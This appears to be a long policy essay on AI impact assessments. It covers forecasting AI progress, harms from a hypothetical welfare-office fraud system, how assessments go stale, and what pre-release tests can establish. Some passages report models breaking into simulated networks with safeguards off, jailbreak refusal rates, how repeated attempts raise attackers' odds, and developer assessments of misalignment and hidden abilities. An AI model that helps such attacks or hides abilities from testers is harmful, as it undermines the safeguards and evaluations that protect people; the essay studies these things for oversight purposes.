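|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single surprise would prove little, since events with a probability of 10% do sometimes happen. But if the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four. The results were not independent, because faster progress in AI would raise every score at once. Even if they were as closely linked as possible, though, the chance would be no more than 2.3%.

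These forecasters overestimated progress on climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture.

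Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual ones, but still didn't beat the trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules tend to predict well. A trend line is still a sensible starting point for an assessor, who may have nothing better.

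Forecasters made similar errors in other contests. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, came closest. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts also expected it to take years before AI could write a school history essay. They kept underestimating such everyday abilities between 2022 and 2024, even after the benchmark results had surprised them.

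Forecasts about mathematics then proved even further off. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had been more pessimistic. Their median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was around 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

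The LEAP panellists were doubtful partly because mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and many thought that current models could apply known techniques but not invent new ones. Some also cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, so part of the low figure may reflect this delay rather than a low opinion of AI. The median also obscured a large disagreement, because a quarter of the experts had given at least an even chance by 2030. An assessor who had asked for the range of opinion as well as the median would have been much less surprised.

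Todd also checked his own 2025 forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of his fellow forecasters, yet the score reached 94% by September 2026. One reason he gives is that progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted a rate between the old one and the new one. The advice to extend the trend is harder to follow when the trend has just changed.

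AI progress almost caught up with another forecast while experts were still making it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports experts' predictions of the longest software task an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a new model could already complete 3.1-hour tasks at that success rate.

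A few people have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July 2026. They had expected a score of 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. However, they underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Todd notes that their scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

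An assessor who has to guess how capable a system will become should probably guess high, without adopting the boldest forecast. This matters most for a system built on a general-purpose model that the provider keeps replacing. Suppose a council installs a chatbot to answer questions about housing, and the assessor writes that tenants won't rely on it in court because it cannot draft a convincing legal letter. She has treated a weakness of the current model as a safeguard. When the provider swaps in a better model, the safeguard disappears without anyone at the council doing anything or even noticing.

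### What will people do with them?

AI's effects on society lag behind its gains in test scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He uses the comparison to explain why he expected driverless cars to spread slowly, since they need regulators' approval city by city. Todd likewise finds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

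This offers little reassurance to someone writing an impact assessment, because the welfare office could wrongly suspend payments to 3,000 people every year without noticeably changing any national statistic.

Predicting what will happen to those people means predicting what other people will do, and users often ignore instructions. Technologies have often ended up with uses that their inventors "did not foresee or perhaps did not actually wish", according to *Taking apart the roads ahead*, a study of past predictions about information technology. General-purpose models make this much easier, because a user only has to type a different request. A caseworker who has permission to summarise letters with a chatbot might paste in a claimant's account of her illness and ask whether she sounds truthful. The office would then be using the chatbot to judge claimants' honesty, a purpose for which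 nobody bought, tested or assessed it.

People also change their behaviour once they know about a system. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes firms that change how they make decisions to stay under a regulatory threshold, much as students plan their courses around the rules rather than learning. In the welfare office, organised fraudsters would try to find out what triggers a high score and avoid it. Honest claimants might stop reporting small changes in their working hours because they have heard that changes attract investigators. The office measured the software's accuracy on people who did not know it existed. Soon all claimants will know about it, so the measured accuracy may no longer hold.

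Feedback can distort the software's predictions even when nobody is trying to game the system. Suppose two districts have the same rate of fraud, 5%, but the office has always been more suspicious of the first. It carries out 800 of its 1,000 investigations there and finds 40 frauds, against 10 from the 200 investigations in the second district. If the provider then trains the software on where the office found fraud, the first district appears to have four times as much, so the software sends 80% of the investigators back there and the following year's figures are the same. An assessor could catch this only if she thought to compare the rate of fraud per investigation in the two districts.

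Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy policy, in which planners expected demand to grow and increased supply just in case, and consumers then used the extra energy. Similarly, a welfare office that expects software to take over its checks may stop recruiting caseworkers, and then need the software because it has too few caseworkers to do the checks.

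A decision can also affect other systems. A claimant whose payment stops may miss her rent. Her landlord's software records the late payment, a bank's credit model uses that record, and a year later the bank refuses her a loan. Each program may have handled its data correctly, and each assessor may have described her own program accurately. Paz calls this kind of harm emergent, meaning that it comes from how the parts are arranged and needs no defective part. His argument is theoretical, and he goes too far when he calls linear models of cause and effect "categorically inappropriate" for such systems. The office can use past cases to predict its share of false alarms reasonably well, but it cannot use them to predict the refused loan.

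*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) also lists layered systems among the reasons algorithmic harms are hard to anticipate. Another reason is that the harms are spread thinly over many people in different places. Three thousand claimants might each believe they alone were unlucky, and no caseworker would see enough of them to suspect a pattern. Operators also experiment on live systems, as social networks do when they adjust what appears in people's feeds, so the assessor may not know which version's effects she is predicting. And an assessment can only deal with harms in a form that an institution can record. Watkins and colleagues warn that the recorded "impacts" may differ greatly from what people actually experience.

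A good test of how well assessors foresee harms would compare their predictions for many AI systems with the incidents that followed, including incidents involving systems they had expected to cause no trouble. Even this would miss thinly spread harms that nobody reports. There is much less evidence on harms than on benchmark scores. In 2021 Watkins and colleagues noted a lack of empirical research on whether algorithmic impact assessments would be effective at all.

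*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Cleo Nardo, 2026) offers a rougher comparison, based on Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of the essay's technical predictions held up. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and his estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was close. His predictions about politics and culture were less accurate. He expected a surge in AI propaganda, AI persuasion that shifted political views, and an internet divided into ideological camps. He has since said that the propaganda was less serious than he had feared and that he was probably wrong about persuasion. The divided internet did not appear either.

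These mistakes in Kokotajlo's essay were false alarms. They suggest that an assessor who assumed the worst, to make up for the harms people overlook, would waste effort on dangers that never arrive. This is only one essay, graded informally, so it can't establish a general rule.

Experts remain very unsure about the overall effect of AI on society. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, experts on average gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans, leaving 30% for anything less important than electricity. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the panel's predictions about harm, including financial losses from cybercrime. These predictions can eventually be checked against what happens, but they cover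 large events, not the consequences of one office's software.

### Harms that people did foresee

This may overstate how hard the consequences are to foresee. Experts understood the effects of some harmful technologies and warned about them in time, but the warnings failed for other reasons.

Leaded petrol is a good example. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that many experts warned of the likely damage to health in 1925, at a one-day hearing on the new fuel in the United States. People had known since Roman times that lead harms the nervous system. Yet countries began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and European countries did not agree to do so together until 1998. In the meantime, according to Genus and Stirling, findings by Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. An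 impact assessment in 1925 could have predicted the harm correctly without stopping companies from selling the petrol.

Several familiar harms from AI also took no special foresight to predict. Anyone who has worked with benefits knows that a wrongly stopped payment leads to debt. People had used software to make fake nude pictures for years before users of the platform X did it with Grok, its built-in chatbot. Genus and Stirling find a similar idea in Collingridge's own work, that similar past decisions can provide the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake, even when nobody yet knows how the new technology will behave. Ball thinks technology companies are notoriously bad at anticipating the effects of their products, but concedes that the cynic who says they don't care "has a point".

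This is convincing about the type of harm, but less so about its size. The assessors of the Louisiana oil store had listed fire as a hazard but expected a small one. Correct warnings are also easier to recognize in hindsight. Historians remember the experts of 1925 because they were right, whereas an assessor receives good and bad warnings together and has to rank them before anything has happened. It seems fair to judge assessors strictly on harms that similar systems have already caused, and more leniently on other harms.

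### Choosing without probabilities

Technology assessment, the older practice of studying new technologies for legislators and the public, has largely given up trying to predict a single future. *Governing AI Through Assessment* (Masai, Carta and Arnaldi, 2025) describes how early assessors borrowed methods from risk assessment and assumed they could forecast a technology's consequences. Later assessors accepted that they often could not, and began to compare several possible futures or to study what people's hopes and fears about a technology reveal about the present. They also involved the people affected, partly because outsiders know about unintended effects that experts miss. For example, a claimant could tell the welfare office how six weeks without money affects a tenancy. The European Parliament wanted Article 27 of the AI Act to require deployers to involve representatives of affected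 people as far as possible, but the final text omits this requirement.

Comparing possible futures may help an assessor think, but the office still has to make one choice. Suppose it flags 10,000 claims a year and can either suspend payment on every flagged claim immediately or keep paying during the six weeks a caseworker takes to check the file. It has imagined three futures but doesn't know how likely each one is. The costs below are in weeks of payment and exclude any money the office later repays or recovers.

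| Future | Honest share of flagged claims | Cost of suspending first (weeks honest people go unpaid) | Cost of paying until checked (weeks paid to dishonest people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software works as it did in the trial | 30% | 18,000 | 42,000 |
| A change in benefit rules confuses it | 60% | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| Fraudsters learn to avoid it | 90% | 54,000 | 6,000 |

If every week of payment counts the same, suspending first is better in the first future and worse in the other two. The choice depends on whether more than half of the flagged claims will be honest. To answer that, the office needs some idea of whether the share is more likely to be above or below 50%, and by how much, but it doesn't need a probability for each future.

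A week's money probably matters more to an honest claimant with rent to pay than to the public budget. Suppose the office decides that it matters three times as much. Suspending first then costs 54,000 in the first future, against 42,000 for paying until checked, and the gap is wider in the other two. The tipping point drops from 50% to 25%, and all three futures are above it. The office can now choose without estimating how likely each future is, but its choice depends on a value judgement, which it should write down where people can object to it.

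Decision theorists have also proposed rules for cases where no option is best in every future. One of them, minimax regret, compares each option with the best one available in the same future and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If all weeks count equally, suspending first falls short by as much as 48,000 weeks, in the third future, while paying until checked never falls short by more than 24,000. The rule therefore selects paying until checked. But if we add a fourth future, in which the software is so accurate that only 5% of flagged claims are honest, the total would be 3,000 weeks for suspending first and 57,000 for paying until checked. Paying until checked would then have the larger maximum shortfall, 54,000 weeks, so the rule would select suspending first.

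Whoever lists the futures can therefore decide the result, perhaps without meaning to. Calling the fourth future far-fetched is a claim about its probability. Scenarios can settle a decision when one option does best in all of them, or when the choice depends entirely on a figure that the office can roughly estimate. Otherwise, somebody has to estimate the odds, even if the estimate is poor.

Such estimates may become easier to obtain. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI forecasting agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville works with a company that makes these agents, but a year earlier he thought they could not compete. An office could ask an agent how likely the benefit rules are to change. The agent would be less useful for predicting how the office's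 own caseworkers will behave, and it would not help with outcomes that nobody thought to ask about.

Within a few months, the office can also measure what share of flagged claims are honest. If it starts by paying flagged claims until they are checked and finds that only 5% are honest, it can change its policy, though it will have overpaid some dishonest claimants. It would also learn the share by suspending payments until the check, but if the share turned out to be 30%, about 750 honest people would have gone six weeks without money in the first three months.

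## How long does an assessment stay true?

When the welfare office measures how many of its flagged claims are honest, the figure describes the months it measured. A recession, a new benefit rule or a new version of the software can make both that figure and the rest of the office's impact assessment out of date.

### Accident, updates and design

For *AI Impermanence* (2025), Brecker, Lins and colleagues held 25 interviews with 26 experts between August and November 2022 about how AI systems change and how those changes affect assessments. The experts, most of them in Europe, were 14 technical specialists such as data scientists, four assessors and eight researchers. The paper uses "assessment" broadly, to include audits and certificates, but an impact assessment relies on many of the same facts about a system and also goes out of date when those facts change.

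They trace changes to three sources: accident, updates and design. A system can change by accident when customers start behaving differently or someone replaces the camera that supplies its images. Much of this is drift, a change in a system's performance caused by changes in its data, users or surroundings. The American grocery delivery company Instacart used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. When the Covid-19 pandemic suddenly changed what people bought in March 2020, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%.

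Zillow, an American property company, used an algorithm to value houses before buying them. When the market changed, the company did not adjust the algorithm and overpaid. Brecker and colleagues put the loss at $304 million, and Zillow closed the scheme in November 2021.

Both companies seem to have noticed the mistakes late, even though they had a commercial interest in spotting them. A welfare office would probably take longer, because most of the harm from a wrongly stopped payment falls on the claimant. The office also couldn't detect some of the drift. If caseworkers investigate only flagged claims, it never finds out whether the software has begun to miss more fraud among the others. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists missing or delayed correct answers among the main difficulties of checking a system in use.

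An update is a deliberate change, such as retraining the model on newer data, adding a feature or extending the system to another region. Brecker's interviewees said that extensions to new regions often failed because developers had overlooked something about the new setting, such as local idioms or a disease that is common there. The developers then had to go back to the earlier model. Retraining can also make a system less accurate or more biased without anyone noticing, which the interviewees gave as one of the main reasons organisations usually leave a working system alone. That protects them from bad updates, but conditions can still change around the system, as they did for Zillow.

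Some systems are designed to keep learning while in use. One researcher gave the example of a face recognition system that keeps learning to identify new employees. If most of the faces it processes are white, it may become better at recognising white faces than others. The interviewees said few systems learned continuously in 2022, partly because organisations could not afford to check them after every round of learning.

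### What the changes do to an assessment

Brecker and colleagues draw eight implications from the interviews. Three concern the difficulty of judging a change. Assessors struggle to tell a good change from a bad one, cannot test a system on events that have not happened yet, and often cannot see what a complex model has learned. For instance, a model may have come to rely on the brightness of a photograph, which nobody notices until the lighting changes. Assessors often have to recheck the whole system after a small change, because new data can alter its behaviour in unexpected places. The monitoring tools available at the time were expensive and detected deviations only after they had happened.

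Another three limit what an assessor could have promised from the start. Rare cases may be missing from the tests, bias can return after developers have removed it, and a result from one region or organisation may not hold in another. In one health project, developers trained a system to detect certain illnesses from the way people walk. It did well in testing but later failed on a person with a rare illness that affects movement differently, and the developers at first blamed the sensor. The assessment had been wrong from the beginning, rather than becoming outdated through a change in the system or the world. Rereading it every month would not have revealed the mistake, because only a patient with the illness could do that.

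Data protection certificates under EU law last for three years, with yearly checks, as long as nothing substantial changes in the system. Brecker and colleagues argue against copying this for AI. A model that perfectly predicted how many rolls a bakery should bake three years ago is probably wrong today, even if nobody has touched it. And a system that is meant to learn would need constant reassessment under a rule that requires it after every substantial change. They want assessors to set a validity period for each system, based on how fast its inputs are changing and how much harm would follow.

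This argument is persuasive about the length of the period, but a fixed date has the advantage that a reluctant operator can't put off reassessment for months by disputing whether a change was substantial. A law could set a maximum interval and still provide for shorter ones for systems that change quickly. Article 27 of the AI Act does neither, because it leaves the deployer to decide whether its assessment needs an update.

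The interviews are evidence of what practitioners had run into and what worried them, but they don't measure how often systems change or how often a change makes an assessment wrong. They also ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about the kind of system many offices have started using since.

### Changes in a rented system

Suppose the welfare office also uses a chatbot to summarise claimants' letters. The office rents the underlying model from a provider, which may replace the model without changing the product's name. The caseworkers' screens would look the same. The new model may write better summaries on average but leave out different details, such as a passing mention of an illness. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version, but only until the provider retires it.

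The office can also change the chatbot itself by editing its instructions, the text the model receives before each letter. An official who adds "point out any inconsistencies" turns a summarising tool into one that casts doubt on claimants. This edit takes a minute and needs no programmer, contract or budget, so people are unlikely to think of the impact assessment when they make it.

New tools can matter even more. If the office connects the chatbot to the payment system without changing the model, a mistake that a caseworker might have spotted in a summary can now stop someone's payments.

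Many chatbots also have a memory, meaning that they keep notes from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. A caseworker's remark that a claimant "always exaggerates" could then affect the chatbot's summary of the claimant's next letter. After six months, two caseworkers who began with the same chatbot may be using noticeably different ones, and the assessor's description may fit neither. In Brecker's terms this is change by design, although the underlying model has not changed.

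Vadlamani and colleagues argue that a modern AI system is rarely a single model. It also includes the data that goes in, the software around the model and the people who act on the output, so testing the model alone gives a narrow view of the system. Users can also change how a system behaves. Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post abuse. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that someone has to keep checking a system for as long as it is in use.

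### How often would the office have to review?

A simple calculation illustrates how long an assessment might stay accurate. It assumes that material changes, meaning ones that make the assessment wrong on an important point, reach the office's system at random, four times a year on average. It also assumes that each review immediately makes the assessment accurate again.

Let λ be the number of changes a year and t the time in years since the last review. The chance that no change has arrived yet is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If T is the time between reviews, averaging that chance over the whole interval gives the share of the time for which the assessment is current:

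(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With four changes a year and a yearly review, this is (1 − 0.018) / 4, or about 25%. The table gives results for other rates of change and review intervals.

| Material changes | Yearly review | Quarterly review | Monthly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve a year | 8% | 32% | 63% |
| Four a year | 25% | 63% | 85% |
| One a year | 63% | 88% | 96% |
| One every five years | 91% | 98% | 99% |

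At four changes a year, moving from yearly to quarterly reviews adds almost 40 percentage points to the share of time an assessment is accurate and requires three extra reviews a year. Moving from quarterly to monthly adds another 22 points but requires eight more reviews. An office with a small staff might reasonably stop at quarterly.

Whether four changes a year is too high an estimate depends on whether the office adopts each new model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, includes a dated log of the models METR has measured. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added GPT-5 and four successors from OpenAI, two of them specialised for coding, and it does not measure every release. An office that always moved to the newest model could easily exceed four changes a year from new models alone, though some of them might make no difference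 to its work. An office that kept one version and did not change its instructions would have far fewer.

The calculation overstates how long an assessment stays current because it assumes that reviews are instant. If the office takes six weeks to write one, there is a 37% chance that another material change will arrive before it finishes. The calculation also treats an assessment as either current or not, which understates how much of it remains valid after a change. A new model may invalidate the estimate of errors but leave the list of affected people accurate.

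The random timing of changes also matters a good deal. If the four changes came on known dates, three months apart, the office could review the system after each one. Its assessment would then be current almost all year, instead of 63% of the time, for the same amount of work. A provider that announces its changes in advance could therefore improve an assessment's accuracy more than the office could by doubling its reviews.

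The Digital Services Act allows up to a year between assessments. On these assumptions, an assessment of a system like the chatbot would be out of date for nine months of that year.

### How fast the models improve

Changes also differ in size, and the largest usually come with a new general-purpose model. METR measures these models by their time horizon. It gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a human expert needs for each. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

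Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update, that the leading models' horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold between yearly reviews, by a factor of 1.8 between quarterly reviews and by a factor of 1.2 between monthly reviews.

A single new release can more than double the horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart, the first with a horizon of about five hours and the second with one of about 12. Cotra warns that the second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

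The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR calculates human working times mainly from people who finished a task. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and other uncertainty about those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time were wrong by 10%, the horizons would still grow between eightfold and thirteenfold in a year.

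However, a tenfold increase does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which suggests that the chart exaggerated progress while models were between 2 and 30 minutes. The leading models are now well past that range, and Fithian finds that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so his correction only slightly reduces the estimate of recent growth.

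The more serious doubt is whether software tasks with clear answers resemble real jobs. METR points out that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messy ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap with OpenAI's was widening. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not find one of the results useful.

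Deciding whether a claimant's letter is sincere is closer to that kind of judgement than to fixing a software bug, so the office should not assume that its chatbot will be ten times better at it next year. But the office has no comparable measurement of how fast models improve at reading letters, and the horizon shows that the chatbot's underlying model may be very different by the next yearly review.

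### From never to every time

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows how abruptly one ability can appear. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break all the way through AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no way in planted for models to find. It took five months to design, build and secure.

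AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break into the network, while a later model, GPT-6 Astra, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 in model use, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The head of AISI wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

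The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without its safeguards, so their absence cannot explain why it failed and its successors succeeded.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found a large but more gradual improvement between the same two models. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

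The two results are compatible because breaking into a network takes many steps, and one failure can end the attack. If an attack takes 20 steps, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack 67% of the time. An assessor who sees a model fail at some step in every attempt may conclude that the danger is remote, even though the next version would need to be only somewhat more reliable at each step to succeed.

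These results matter even to an office that never changes its own software. Its assessment might rate the theft of claimants' records as unlikely because an attack would take a skilled team several weeks. That estimate depends on attackers' abilities, so it can become false as those abilities improve.

### More capable does not always mean more harmful

A model's ability to break into a network leads to harm only if someone wants to attack, gets the model to cooperate and gets past the network's defenders. Companies change their safeguards along with their models. OpenAI reports that in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who does get past the safeguards now has a much more capable assistant.

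Repeated attempts would also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through to Astra at least once, and would almost certainly get through to Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, so repeated attempts should become harder. These figures are not enough to determine whether the overall danger rose or fell between the two models.

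A better model could help claimants in the welfare office, but it could also harm more of them, because caseworkers may come to trust it and check less carefully. In the earlier example, caseworkers caught half of 3,000 false alarms a year, so 1,500 honest people still lost their payments. Suppose a new version reduces the false alarms to 2,000. If caseworkers still catch half, 1,000 people wrongly lose their payments. If they catch only a fifth, 1,600 do, more than before. The provider could truthfully advertise the new version as an improvement, and the office would see the extra harm only if it looked at what its caseworkers did with the scores.

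The office therefore needs to review its assessment when a new model enters its own system, when the system gets new powers or uses, or when new models give outsiders new ways to attack or deceive it. It doesn't need to rewrite the assessment every time a laboratory announces a record.

### Systems that can wait a year

Yearly review is enough for a system that rarely changes in ways that matter and would do little harm if it went wrong for a few months. Under the earlier assumptions, if a material change happens only once every five years, an assessment reviewed yearly is current about 90% of the time. A system is more likely to be that stable if it has a fixed model, one task and controlled inputs, and if nobody gains by fooling it.

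Brecker and colleagues give the example of a machine that sorts tomatoes by colour. New lamps or an ageing camera could make it less accurate, but the result would be some tomatoes in the wrong crate, where a worker would soon see them. They accept that a company may skip reassessment in this case to save money, but call it unacceptable to do so for credit, hiring and factory robots that work near people.

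A system with only one task is not necessarily stable. Zillow's algorithm, for example, only valued houses. A bank can leave a credit model untouched for years while interest rates, wages and its customers change. The welfare office's fraud software also has one task, but new benefit rules and new methods of fraud could make it inaccurate within months. The office would do better to compare the flagged claims with its caseworkers' findings every quarter, even if it leaves a full review until the end of the year.

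A program that only calculates benefits from rules set in law is a better candidate for yearly review. If its only material change is the new rates legislators set each April, a review right after that change keeps the assessment current all year, while a review in January would leave it out of date from April to December.

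## What can tests before release establish about the most capable models?

The welfare office has to rely on the developer for most of what its impact assessment says about the model behind its chatbot. The developer tests each new model before releasing it, mainly for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and much less for whether the model misreads claimants' letters.

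### From tests to a decision

Developers usually begin with capability tests, which measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get a dangerous result from it. Testers often switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse, as AISI did in its network simulations, so that a refusal doesn't hide an ability. Safeguard tests then measure whether people can get past the refusals and filters once they are back on. A model that could help a novice hacker may still be fit for release if its safeguards stop people from getting that help.

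The developer writes up the results in a system card, model report or risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long argument. Its section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also lists reasons the argument might fail, including that a model's abilities might change suddenly with scale. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

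The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or hold it back. Like the head of the welfare office, they have an interest in the result.

Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that breaks into a simulated network once has the ability, but even after a hundred failures, a different prompt, better tools or more time might still have worked. The result therefore depends partly on how hard the testers tried. It also depends on whether the tasks were difficult enough, and Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

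### What Europe and California require

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but providers that don't sign must satisfy the Commission another way.

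A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a framework stating in advance what level of risk it will accept. It must then test the model for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already on the market or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The company should send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on sale, though the code allows a short delay in some cases.

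The company must update this report when something undermines its conclusions. It must update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless that model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires publication more than testing. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a summary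 of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular tests or require an outside evaluator, and companies may redact trade secrets. But it covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

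Under SB 53, "catastrophic" roughly means that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Thousands of wrongly stopped benefit payments would fall well short of that threshold, so the office will learn little about its own claimants from these reports.

### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests for some harmful behaviour and the model passes them all. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

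(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the developer would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. The table applies this bound to a model that people use ten million times a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible |
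|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the actual number of failures may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 3,000 a day. A single failure in those tests would raise the limit to about 4,700. Whether this matters depends on the behaviour, since a company could accept 3,000 clumsy summaries a day but not 3,000 sets of instructions for a weapon.

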